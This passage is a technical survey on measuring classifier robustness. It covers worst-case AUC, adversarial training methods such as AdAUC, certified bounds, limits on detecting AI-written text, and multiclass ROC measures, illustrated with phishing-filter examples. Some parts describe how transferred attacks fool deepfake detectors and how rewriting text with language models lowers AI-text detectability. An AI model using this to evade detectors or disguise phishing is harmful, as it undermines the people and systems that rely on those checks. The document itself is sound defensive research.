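The black-box result came from a single substitute, trained on images from the same generator as the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) examined how much the choice of substitute matters. They trained 60 detectors using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fake images. They then used each detector to alter 2,000 fake images with two attack methods, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors. They measured success rate rather than AUC, defined as the share of previously caught fakes that passed as real at a fixed threshold.

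With a single substitute, the two attack methods, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, had average success rates of 7% and 20%. Similar detectors were much more vulnerable to each other's attacks. Sharing a network design raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22 percentage points, and sharing the kind of pretraining raised CW-EOT's by 21.

The researchers also counted an image as a success if any of its altered versions fooled the target. By that count, the average success rate was 96%, or 64% when they excluded substitutes that had the target's network design or were trained on its full set of fakes. These figures are upper limits, since an attacker would need some way to find out which version works. Even so, a good result against one substitute, or against the average of many, is weak evidence of robustness. Keeping a detector secret offers limited protection if an attacker can make repeated attempts.

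### Why AUC is still worth reporting

AUC uses every pair of a positive and a negative, so a small test can measure it much more reliably than the TPR at a low FPR. With 500 positives and 500 negatives from the model with two bell curves, the standard error is about 0.009 for the AUC of 0.921 and about 7 percentage points for the TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%. If an attack lowers all the positives' scores by 0.5, the AUC drops by 0.065, or seven standard errors, while the TPR drops by 17 points, or two and a half standard errors. The TPR better reflects how the attack affects the operator, but the AUC is more likely to show that a uniform drop in scores was not due to chance.

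Unlike AUC, a TPR at a fixed FPR also depends on a limit that someone has to choose. Studies use 5%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.001%, so their results are not comparable. A researcher who picks the limit after seeing the curves can make a detector look much better or worse, as the jump from 11% to 100% for SAA on Llama-2 shows.

At strict FPR limits, the TPR is often zero for every detector, so it can't show which is closest to working. On Llama-2, all four internal detectors had a TPR of 0 for SAA at a nominal FPR of 1%, but their AUCs ranged from 0.765 for HiddenDetect to 0.957 for GradSafe. At 5%, GradSafe caught 81% of the SAA prompts and HiddenDetect still caught none. *Beyond AUROC* therefore keeps AUC as a measure of ranking, alongside the TPR for each attack family and the realised FPR on traffic like that in use.

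## Worst-case AUC: attacks, training and guarantees

Testing a classifier against one attack shows how far that attack lowers the AUC, but another attack, or the same one with more steps, might lower it further. The worst-case AUC is the lowest value that any attacker can cause within a stated limit on changes to the inputs. Testers usually can't calculate it exactly for a large neural network, but they can find upper and lower bounds on it, and researchers have trained classifiers to keep it high.

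### Definition

Let s(x) be the score of an input x, and let B(x) contain every version of x that the limit allows, such as all images whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε. The data contain m positives, x₁ to xₘ, and n negatives, z₁ to zₙ. If the attacker can alter only the positives,

worst-case AUC = min over all x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) of [number of pairs with s(x′ᵢ) > s(zⱼ)] / (m × n)

If the attacker can alter both classes,

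worst-case AUC = min over all x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) and z′ⱼ ∈ B(zⱼ) of [number of pairs with s(x′ᵢ) > s(z′ⱼ)] / (m × n)

Ties count as half a pair, as before.

The attacker can minimise the AUC by treating each example separately, even though each belongs to many pairs. As shown earlier, lowering a positive's score can't correct the order of any of its pairs. The attacker should therefore choose the version of each positive with the lowest score, Lᵢ, whatever happens to the negatives. Similarly, it should choose the version of each negative with the highest score, Uⱼ. The worst-case AUC is the share of pairs with Lᵢ > s(zⱼ) if the attacker alters only positives, and the share with Lᵢ > Uⱼ if the attacker alters both classes.

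Suppose an attacker can move any score in the earlier list of ten examples by up to 0.12.

| Attack | Scores of the three positives | Correctly ordered pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 | 15 of 21 | 0.714 |
| Positives only | 0.83, 0.78, 0.08 | 13 of 21 | 0.619 |
| Both classes | 0.83, 0.78, 0.08, with every negative 0.12 higher | 11 of 21 | 0.524 |

In a real classifier the possible change in score differs from input to input, so the attacker has to search for each Lᵢ and Uⱼ separately.

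The same altered inputs also give the lowest TPR and the highest FPR at every threshold, so they produce the lowest possible ROC curve as well as the lowest area. They also minimise average precision, because the precision at the k-th positive from the top is k/(k + n), where n is the number of negatives ranked above it, and this attack makes n as large as possible. A tester who has found the worst version of every example therefore doesn't need a separate attack for each of these measures.

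The argument assumes that each input has a single score, so it doesn't carry over directly to several classes. It also assumes that the attacker can alter each input independently. It therefore fails if the attacker must add the same patch or the same words to every input, because a patch that lowers one positive's score may raise another's. It also fails if the total change to all inputs is limited, because changing one example leaves less change available for the others.

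### Does the attack have to consider pairs?

Hou and colleagues built AdAUC to train classifiers against attacks on AUC. They state that the attacker's problem can't in general be split into a separate problem for each example, so altering one positive would require calculations with every negative, which would make training impractically slow.

The argument above shows that the problem splits for AUC itself. It also splits for AdAUC's loss, which is (1 − t)² for a pair whose positive outscores its negative by t. AdAUC's scores lie between 0 and 1, so t lies between −1 and 1, where the loss always falls as t rises. The version of a positive with the lowest score therefore causes the greatest loss in every pair that includes that positive.

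The negatives don't affect the individual steps of a standard gradient attack either. The gradient of the total loss with respect to a positive's pixels is the gradient of that positive's own score multiplied by a negative number, and the negatives affect only the size of that number. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in AdAUC, keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the size doesn't change the step.

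Yang, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training With Loss-Agnostic Perturbations*. They proved that under mild conditions AdAUC can use attacks on the score, or on an ordinary loss for each example, with equivalent results. They also objected that the original method implicitly assumes the attacker knows that the defender trained with an AUC-based loss. An attacker who can lower a positive example's score doesn't need to know this.

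Pairs still matter in the other half of training, when the program adjusts the model. Changing the model's parameters moves all the scores at once, and whether this helps depends on how the scores of positives move relative to those of negatives.

### How AdAUC works

AdAUC starts from the average of (1 − t)² over all pairs. Let a and b be the mean scores of the positives and negatives, and v⁺ and v⁻ the variances of those scores. The difference t has mean a − b and variance v⁺ + v⁻, so

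average loss = v⁺ + v⁻ + (1 − a + b)²

For the ten examples, averaging the loss over all 21 pairs gives 0.811. The formula gives the same value using only two means and two variances. Minimising the loss pushes the class means apart and makes the scores within each class more similar.

A program that trains on small batches doesn't know the means for the whole data set. AdAUC therefore treats a and b as adjustable numbers that training pulls towards the class means, and adds a third number, α, that training pulls towards b − a. Each example then has a loss of its own. With p for the prevalence and s for the example's score, the parts that depend on s are

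positive: (1 − p) × [(s − a)² − 2(1 + α)s]

negative: p × [(s − b)² + 2(1 + α)s]

For each batch, training then goes through three steps:

1. The program attacks every image in the batch with PGD, changing the pixels within the limit ε to increase that image's loss.
2. It adjusts α to increase the average loss on the attacked images.
3. It adjusts a, b and the model's parameters to reduce that loss.

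Once a, b and α have reached their targets, the loss always rises when a positive's score falls or a negative's score rises. The attack in the first step therefore lowers the scores of positives and raises those of negatives, as the definition of worst-case AUC requires. One variant makes the attacks gradually stronger. It measures how close each attack is to converging and accepts rough attacks only early in training.

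The order of the steps needs justification, because strictly the defender should choose a and b after seeing the attack. Hou and colleagues add a term that makes the attacker's problem concave, which lets them change the order without changing the solution. They also prove that training approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, though such a point need not give the best classifier. The proof requires a ratio of two smoothness constants to be at most 7/6, a strict condition that deep networks may not meet.

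### Results from 2022

Hou and colleagues tested AdAUC on unbalanced versions of the standard image sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits). They removed images until the rarest class had 1% as many as the most common one. They combined half of the classes into a positive class and the rest into a negative class, which gave about one positive to nine negatives. The white-box attacks altered images from both the positive and negative classes.

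The table compares AdAUC with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which treats each example separately. "With attacks" means training on images altered by gradually stronger attacks. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. The last column gives the lowest AUC under any of the six attacks in the study.

| Data set | Training | AUC, no attack | AUC, PGD-20 | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
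| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.726 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | Cross-entropy with attacks | 0.683 | 0.432 | 0.431 |
| | AdAUC loss without attacks | 0.789 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| | AdAUC with attacks | 0.753 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 0.638 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| | Cross-entropy with attacks | 0.620 | 0.268 | 0.265 |
| | AdAUC loss without attacks | 0.646 | 0.121 | 0.004 |
| | AdAUC with attacks | 0.631 | 0.407 | 0.397 |
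| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 0.974 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Cross-entropy with attacks | 0.955 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| | AdAUC loss without attacks | 0.990 | 0.391 | 0.365 |
| | AdAUC with attacks | 0.985 | 0.932 | 0.931 |

Ordinary training gives almost no protection. On all three data sets, the attack puts nearly every positive below nearly every negative. AdAUC training with attacks prevents this reversal, but the resulting classifier ranks pairs about as well as chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100. It remains useful only on the easy digits. However, white-box attacks on every image are a severe test.

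On CIFAR-10, AdAUC beats cross-entropy by about 10 percentage points of AUC under attack. It already leads by 7 points without an attack, so much of the advantage comes from better ranking in general. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 1 point without an attack and 14 points with one, which is better evidence of added robustness. The published results include no margins of error.

Hou and colleagues also suggest that training on clean images with the AdAUC loss gives some robustness, but the results on the two CIFAR sets don't support this. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.189 under 10 steps of PGD and 0.006 under 20. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.121 under 20 steps of PGD and 0.004 under another attack.

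AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers use as a demanding test of accuracy, left a higher AUC than PGD-20 in 17 of the study's 18 comparisons. A likely reason is that it is designed to produce wrong labels. Pushing the score of an already mislabeled image further does not serve that purpose, although it could still put more pairs in the wrong order.

### One budget for the whole data set

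In 2023, two groups published methods that they both abbreviated as DRAUC. *Doubly Robust AUC Optimization against Noisy and Adversarial Samples* (Zhang et al., 2023) combines adversarial training with self-paced learning, which starts with easy examples and adds harder ones later to limit the harm from wrongly labelled data.

The other method, by Dai and colleagues, limits the average squared change over all examples instead of the change to each one. An attacker with such a budget can alter a few examples drastically, and a rare class is then cheap to attack. Suppose all positives have a score of x⁺ and all negatives a lower score of x⁻, and the attacker pays for changes in these scores. The cheapest way to reverse the ranking is to bring the two classes together at their overall mean, after which the slightest further push reduces the AUC to 0. The cost is

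p × (1 − p) × (x⁺ − x⁻)²

Dai and colleagues give an example with one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01. The positive drops to 0.0198, while the negatives hardly move. The formula gives a cost of 0.0095 (the paper gives 0.0097, apparently because it did not square the difference). With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the cost would be 0.24, about 25 times as much.

A classifier trained against this attacker would be trained on positives that look just like negatives but are still labelled positive. Dai and colleagues therefore give each class its own budget. In the same example, reversing the ranking by moving both classes halfway then requires a budget of 0.24 in each class, however rare the positives are. They report improvements on corrupted versions of standard image sets. Corruption isn't aimed at a particular classifier, so those results are weak evidence about deliberate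 attacks.

### Robust average precision

When positives are rare, altering a single example can have a large effect on average precision (AP). *Maximization of Average Precision for Deep Learning with Adversarial Ranking Robustness* (Li, Tong and Yang, 2023) describes a truck detector whose AP fell from 1.0 to 0.6 after an attack on one image, while its accuracy stayed at 0.9.

Their training method combines a loss for AP on unaltered images with a penalty for changes in the ranking. The penalty measures how much an attack changes each image's probability of being ranked first, which is taken to be proportional to e^s for an image with score s. The attacks target each image separately, as they would in use.

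The next table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over ten tasks, each with one class as positive and the other nine as negative. The attacks are white-box with a limit of 8/255, and APGD is a stronger version of PGD. TRADES is a well-known method for training classifiers to stay accurate under attack.

| Training | AP, no attack | AP, PGD | AP, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.894 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
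| Maximising AP without attacks | 0.901 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| TRADES | 0.563 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Ranking penalty | 0.635 | 0.295 | 0.259 |
| Ranking penalty plus a penalty for each image | 0.653 | 0.330 | 0.325 |

With 10% positives, random scores give an AP of about 0.1, and the lowest possible AP, when every negative outscores every positive, is 0.052. The attacks therefore almost completely reverse the rankings produced by the two models trained without them. The method with both penalties is better than TRADES with and without an attack, but it loses about a quarter of the AP on unaltered images. Li and colleagues write that their methods remain superior under APGD. On CIFAR-10 this is true of the version with both penalties, but the ranking penalty alone does worse than TRADES.

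They also trained classifiers against joint attacks, which target the ranking of all images together. On CIFAR-10 this made little difference, with an AP under PGD of 0.301 compared with 0.295 for separate attacks. On a task of recognising rainy weather in driving scenes, training against separate attacks gave the better classifier, with an AP of 0.255 compared with 0.210. Neither result suggests that defenders need to train against joint attacks.

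### Why training on pairs can stall

Training for a high AUC can fail even without an attacker. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, examined cases where training hardly corrected the many positives that scored far below negatives.

Each training step has an average direction plus random variation that depends on the examples in the batch. If the effects of the badly ordered pairs largely cancel out, the average direction is of little use, and progress depends on the random variation. For a batch of B positives and B negatives, the variance of a step normally shrinks like 1/B. When training uses pairs, the contributions of individual examples can cancel too, and the variance then shrinks like 1/B², so the time needed to escape grows like B² instead of B. In a simple simulation, 76% of runs escaped with the larger variation and 3% with the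 smaller.

The choice of loss affects how often this happens. The hinge loss gives every insufficiently separated pair the same weight, while the squared hinge gives more weight to worse pairs and none to pairs that are far enough apart. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On one task of judging whether a sentence follows from another, the model's AUC was 62% with the hinge loss and 86% with the squared hinge. Training with ordinary cross-entropy first and then switching to the hinge loss raised the hinge result to 83%.

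AdAUC's loss avoids the hinge's weakness. Its scores can't differ by more than 1, so (1 − t)² is the same as a squared hinge with a margin of 1. A poor starting point could still be a problem, especially since attacks during training are designed to create badly ordered pairs. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Their results also suggest that the benefit of training for AUC can be small. Cross-entropy alone came within two percentage points of the best method on all eight language tasks reported for Qwen.

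### Measured attacks and certified bounds

The AUC measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case AUC, because the attack may not find the lowest possible score for each positive, and a higher score for a positive can raise the AUC but never lower it. AdAUC's AUC under attack on CIFAR-10 is 0.528, so its worst-case AUC on those test images is 0.528 or lower.

Testers who have run several attacks can tighten this bound by combining the attacks example by example. Suppose one attack pushes half of the positives below all negatives and leaves the rest above them, and another attack does the same to the other half. Each gives an AUC of 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores for each positive gives an AUC of 0, which an attacker can achieve by choosing the better attack for each input.

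A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change can move a score beyond a certain value. Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain such a proof. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values that the attacker could give it, then calculates an interval for the output of each layer in turn. Suppose a unit computes 2u − w, with u = 0.5 and w = 0.3, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The output is 0.7 without an attack, and under attack it can range from 0.4 (when u = 0.4 and w = 0.4) to 1.0 (when u = 0.6 and w = 0.2).

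These intervals always contain the true values, but they are often wider than necessary. If a later unit subtracts one copy of u from another, the true result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make the bound useless unless training keeps the intervals narrow.

Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, applied the method to detecting inputs unlike the training data. A classifier of digits, for example, should not be confident about a picture of a letter. The unfamiliar inputs are the positives, and a suitable score is 1 minus the classifier's confidence, so an attacker tries to raise the confidence. Interval bounds give an upper limit on the confidence for any altered version of an input. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained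 the classifier to keep that limit low on a collection of unfamiliar images, and the guarantees carried over to other collections. The digit classifier could tell letters from digits even though it had seen no letters in training.

Since the worst change to each example doesn't depend on the others, bounds on individual scores give a bound on the AUC. A certified AUC for attacks on positives is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive's lowest score allowed by the proof is still above the negative's score. To compare the three values on the ten examples, suppose the attacker can lower each positive's score by 0.12, the tester's attack lowers it by only 0.08, and the proof can rule out only changes larger than 0.23.

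| | Largest fall in a positive's score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Measured under the attack | 0.08 | 0.714 |
| True worst case | 0.12 | 0.619 |
| Certified | 0.23 | 0.524 |

A tester would know only that the worst-case AUC is between 0.524 and 0.714. The measured value is the same as without an attack, so a tester who saw only that value might conclude that the classifier is unaffected.

Guarantees have often reduced performance without an attack. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) notes that an earlier method based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, had a clearly lower AUC than the best detectors even when there was no attack. The paper's own method keeps interval guarantees for unfamiliar inputs with almost no loss in classification or ordinary detection performance. Such a guarantee covers only the type and size of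 change assumed in the proof, so it would not apply if an attacker rotated the image or replaced it with another.

### A ceiling for every detector

A certified bound applies to one classifier, but if an attacker can make positives closely resemble negatives, the AUC of every possible detector is also limited. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this limit for detectors of AI-written text.

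It depends on the total variation distance V between the two classes. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines V as the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI-written text belongs to the set and the probability that a human-written one does. V is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

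At any threshold, the texts that a detector labels positive form such a set, and the TPR and FPR are its two probabilities. Their difference can't exceed V, so

TPR ≤ min(1, FPR + V)

The ROC curve must therefore stay below a line that starts at a TPR of V, rises with a slope of 1 until it reaches a TPR of 1, and then stays flat. The area under that line is

∫₀^(1−V) (u + V) du + V = (1 − V)²/2 + V(1 − V) + V = 1/2 + V − V²/2

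| V | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A detector reaches the AUC ceiling in the table only if the two classes are identical wherever they overlap. In the earlier model with two bell curves of equal width, V is 0.683 and the ceiling is 0.950, but no detector that uses only those scores can exceed an AUC of 0.921. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the ceiling as attainable by a detector that labels a text as AI-written when a machine is at least as likely as a human to have produced it. That detector's TPR exceeds its FPR by V, but the difference is usually smaller at other thresholds.

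The ceiling applies to the inputs after an attack. If an attacker can reduce V to 0.1 by rewriting AI-generated text, the worst-case AUC of every detector is at most 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that attackers can use advanced language models to imitate human writing, and in their experiments the estimated V fell as the models improved. A provider can increase V by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's text.

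Longer samples also help the defender. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that for any V above 0, the distance between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Suppose each sentence's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.25 higher for AI-written sentences. V is then 0.10 for one sentence, and no detector can have an AUC above 0.595. For 100 independent sentences, V is 0.79 and the limit on AUC is 0.978. Sentences in the same document are not independent, so a real text of that length would provide less evidence.

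The ceiling is hard to use as a test of a particular system because V depends on the true distributions of all possible texts, which can only be estimated. It also doesn't show how close a practical detector comes to it, since two classes may never overlap and still be very hard to tell apart with available methods.

### Accuracy against perturbation size

Some research on attacks reports an area under a different curve, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the perturbation limit ε on the horizontal one. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, call it the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC):

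AUAC = (1/ε_max) × ∫₀^ε_max accuracy(ε) dε

The normalized area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation limit is the average accuracy over all limits up to ε_max. It uses the classifier's final labels, so it doesn't measure how well scores rank positives above negatives, and a value of 0.5 has no special meaning. Unlike an ROC curve, which varies the threshold on a fixed set of inputs, this curve varies the perturbation limit and keeps the decision rule fixed.

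Bouniot and colleagues introduced the measure because some classifiers withstand small changes better and others large ones, which a test at a single ε can't show. But the result depends on where the curve ends. They use two endpoints, 16/255, beyond which people start to notice the changes, and 30/255, beyond which the image becomes hard to recognise. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time up to a limit of 8/255 and always wrong beyond it, and another is right 40% of the time at every limit. The first has the larger area under the curve when the curve ends at 16/255, but the second does when it ends at 30/255.

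| | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate up to 8/255, then 0% | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 40% accurate throughout | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The choice of ε_max decides which classifier looks more robust. Worst-case AUC at a single ε raises the same concern, so reporting it at several values of ε is more informative. In the model with two bell curves, shifts of 0.5 and 1 lowered the AUC to 0.86 and 0.76, and a shift of 2 would lower it to 0.50.

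## ROC and AUC with more than two classes

Many classifiers choose among more than two classes. For example, a mail filter may sort messages into legitimate mail, advertising and phishing, which is mail meant to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Such a filter usually gives each message a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

A two-class ROC curve is drawn from one score and shows the trade-off between two kinds of error. With three classes, such as legitimate mail, advertising and phishing, there are six kinds of error, because a message from each class can be mistaken for either of the other two. With ten classes there are 90. If an operator makes the filter more sensitive to phishing, the extra false alarms may come from legitimate mail, advertising or both. One curve can't show all these trade-offs, so researchers either average several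 two-class AUCs or replace the curve with a surface.

### One class against the rest

The examples below use eight invented messages. The filter classifies all of them correctly except message 8, a phishing message that it labels as legitimate.

| Message | True class | Legitimate score | Advertising score | Phishing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legitimate | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Legitimate | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
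| 3 | Legitimate | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Legitimate | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Advertising | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Advertising | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 7 | Phishing | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 8 | Phishing | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The one-vs-rest method treats one class as positive and all the others as negative, and ranks the examples by their score for the positive class. Two phishing messages and six others make 12 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order: message 8, which is phishing, has a phishing score of 0.29, while message 4, which is not, has 0.38. The AUC for phishing is therefore 11/12, or 0.917. The AUC is 13/16, or 0.813, for legitimate mail and 1 for advertising.

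scikit-learn's *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, a guide from a widely used software library, describes three ways to combine these results:

| Average | Method | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Plain mean of the one-vs-rest AUCs | 0.910 |
| Weighted | Mean weighted by the number of examples in each class | 0.885 |
| Micro | One AUC from all the scores in a single list | 0.930 |

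The micro average counts the eight messages' scores for their true classes as positives and their 16 scores for wrong classes as negatives. It therefore compares one message's phishing score with another's advertising score, even if the two are on different scales. Dividing every phishing score by 10 would leave all three one-vs-rest AUCs unchanged but lower the micro average from 0.930 to 0.828.

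The micro average can also be high for a useless classifier. Suppose 90% of messages are legitimate, 9% are advertising and 1% are phishing, and a filter gives every message the scores 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 without reading it. Each one-vs-rest AUC is 0.5, but the micro average is 0.945. The guide recommends micro over macro averaging for highly unbalanced classes, but later warns that the majority class can dominate the micro average, as it does here.

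### Hand and Till's M

Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proposed comparing the classes two at a time. For classes i and j, they define Â(i|j) as the probability that a random member of j has a lower score for class i than a random member of i. Each pair of classes has two such values, because the score for either class can rank the examples. M is the mean of these values over all pairs of c classes:

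M = 2 / [c(c − 1)] × Σ [Â(i|j) + Â(j|i)] / 2, summed over all pairs with i < j

For the eight messages, this gives:

| Pair | Ranked by the score for the class named first | Ranked by the score for the other class | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and advertising | 8/8 | 8/8 | 1 |
| Legitimate and phishing | 5/8 | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| Advertising and phishing | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1 |

M is the mean of the last column, 0.917. The separate values also show that the filter is weak only at telling phishing from legitimate mail.

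M is 0.5 for random scores however many classes there are, but values from problems with different numbers of classes are not comparable. Hand and Till show this with bell curves of equal width spaced evenly along a line. If neighbouring curves are one standard deviation apart, their formulas give:

| Classes | M | Highest possible accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 59% |
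| 5 | 0.88 | 51% |

Adding classes makes the classifier's task harder, but it also adds pairs of classes that are far apart and easy to separate, which raises M. Hand and Till ranked three classifiers on each of eight real data sets, and M and accuracy gave different rankings on four of them.

### The volume under the ROC surface

Some classes have a natural order, such as low, medium and high risk, and a single score may be enough to separate them. Two thresholds then divide the scores into three ranges. Nakas (2014), in *Developments in ROC Surface Analysis and Assessment of Diagnostic Markers*, describes how to plot the share of each class that falls in its correct range. Moving the two thresholds produces a surface inside a cube, and the volume under it is

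VUS = P(X₁ < X₂ < X₃)

where X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the scores of one random example from each class, in the expected order. Random scores can fall in six equally likely orders, so the chance level is 1/6. For k ordered classes it is 1/k!, which is less than one in three million for ten classes.

A volume under the ROC surface can therefore be a respectable result even if the same value would be a poor AUC. *bcROCsurface* (To Duc, 2017) estimates volumes of 0.52 to 0.56, over three times the chance level, for a blood marker that separates benign ovarian tumours, early cancers and late cancers.

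The volume under the ROC surface can't exceed the AUC of any pair of classes, because three scores are in the right order only if every pair of them is. If an attack completely reverses the order of two classes, the volume falls to 0, while the mean AUC of the three pairs can still be 2/3. This makes the volume useful for a filter that delivers, quarantines or blocks messages according to a single risk score.

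It doesn't suit classes without a natural order. Nakas also covers an intermediate case in which one class should score below two others, whose own order doesn't matter. For example, legitimate mail should get a lower suspicion score than either advertising or phishing. The chance level in this case is 1/3.

### Which measures depend on the class mix

A two-class AUC stays the same when prevalence changes, but a one-vs-rest AUC may not, because "the rest" is a mixture of classes. The AUC for class A is a weighted mean:

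AUC of A against the rest = Σ (share of class j in the rest) × Â(A|j)

Suppose a classifier separates A from B with an AUC of 0.99 and A from C with an AUC of 0.70.

| Make-up of the rest | AUC of A against the rest |
|---|---|
| 90% B, 10% C | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961 |
| 50% B, 50% C | 0.845 |
| 10% B, 90% C | 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.729 |

The classifier is the same in every row. All three averages of one-vs-rest results have this dependence, including the macro average, which gives each class the same weight but still lets the make-up of the rest vary with the class mix. *GANet* (2026), on a small neural network for identifying plant diseases, averages one-vs-rest curves over 38 classes and notes that the method can be sensitive to class imbalance. M and the volume under the surface don't depend on the mix, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

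If all classes have the same number of examples, the macro average equals M, because every Â(i|j) then has the same weight in both. scikit-learn's example has 25 test flowers from each of three iris species, and the macro average and M are both 0.78. The AUC for virginica against the rest is 0.77, but its pairwise values are 0.64 and 0.90, so the one-vs-rest figure alone doesn't show how hard virginica is to tell from one of the other species.

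The two averages can favour different models. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) reports both for iNaturalist 2018, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals in which some species are much rarer than others. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 96.6% on the pairwise average and 97.7% on the one-vs-rest average. Switching to the hinge loss after a cross-entropy warm-up raised the pairwise average to 99.7% but lowered the one-vs-rest average slightly, to 97.3%.

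### How averages hide a failed class

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, one of which makes up 0.1% of the examples, and every pairwise AUC is 0.99. If the classifier can then no longer tell the rare class from the others, the AUC of every pair that includes that class falls to 0.5.

| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.99 | 0.892 |
| Macro one-vs-rest | 0.99 | 0.941 |
| Weighted one-vs-rest | 0.99 | 0.989 |

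The rare class belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs, so it has a fifth of the influence on M. It has a tenth of the influence on the macro average and almost none on the other classes' AUCs, because it is a tiny part of the rest that each is compared with. A macro average of 0.941 would still look good to most readers. The weighted average hardly changes, and it would hide a classifier's failure on almost any class that is rare enough, though in security the rare class is often the one that matters most.

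### Attacks that aim at any error or at a chosen class

An attacker of a two-class filter can cause only one kind of error for a given input. With more classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier picks the class the attacker wants. A phishing message labelled as advertising may go to the junk folder, so a criminal would rather have it labelled as legitimate.

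*A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a loss that reflects this difference by having a separate value for each wrong class. The value is 1 if some permitted change makes the classifier choose that class, −1 if no permitted change causes any error, and 0 if the attacker can cause an error but cannot make the classifier choose that class.

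Suppose an attacker can turn message 7, the phishing message that the filter caught, into either of two versions. The first has scores of 0.90 for legitimate, 0.04 for advertising and 0.06 for phishing, and the second has 0.14, 0.80 and 0.06.

| Measure | No attack | Disguised as legitimate | Disguised as advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate against the rest | 0.813 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Advertising against the rest | 1 | 1 | 0.833 |
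| Phishing against the rest | 0.917 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Macro average | 0.910 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Legitimate and phishing | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.563 |
| Advertising and phishing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.917 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

An untargeted attacker could use either version. Both cut the message's phishing score from 0.51 to 0.06 and lower the AUC for phishing against the rest by the same amount. That AUC, or the values Â(phishing|j) for every other class j, therefore reveals an untargeted attack on phishing messages.

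M is also the same for both versions, so it can't show which class the attacker aimed at. The pairwise values can, especially if the tester keeps the two directions separate. Â(legitimate|phishing) falls from 0.625 to 0.25 when the attacker disguises the message as legitimate, but rises to 0.75 when the attacker disguises it as advertising. Â(advertising|phishing) stays at 1 with the legitimate disguise and falls to 0.5 with the advertising disguise. For a targeted attack, the value to watch is the one computed by ranking examples by their score for the target class.

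### Why there is no single worst change

With two classes, the lowest-scoring version of a positive is the worst for every pair that includes that positive. With several classes, the worst version differs from one curve to another. Disguising the message as legitimate mail worsens the curve for legitimate mail the most but doesn't affect the curve for advertising. Disguising it as advertising worsens the advertising curve and improves the one for legitimate mail.

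A tester might run a separate attack on each one-vs-rest curve and average the lowest AUCs. Here that gives (0.625 + 0.833 + 0.417)/3 = 0.625. No attacker can cause this value, because the message would need a legitimate score of 0.90 and an advertising score of 0.80 at once. The lowest macro average that either version can cause is 0.681. In general,

mean of the separate worst-case AUCs ≤ worst-case mean AUC

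The left side is useful as a guarantee, but it may overstate the damage. It is a lower bound only if each separate value is the true worst case or a proven lower bound on it. The mean of results from ordinary attacks could be above or below the worst-case mean.

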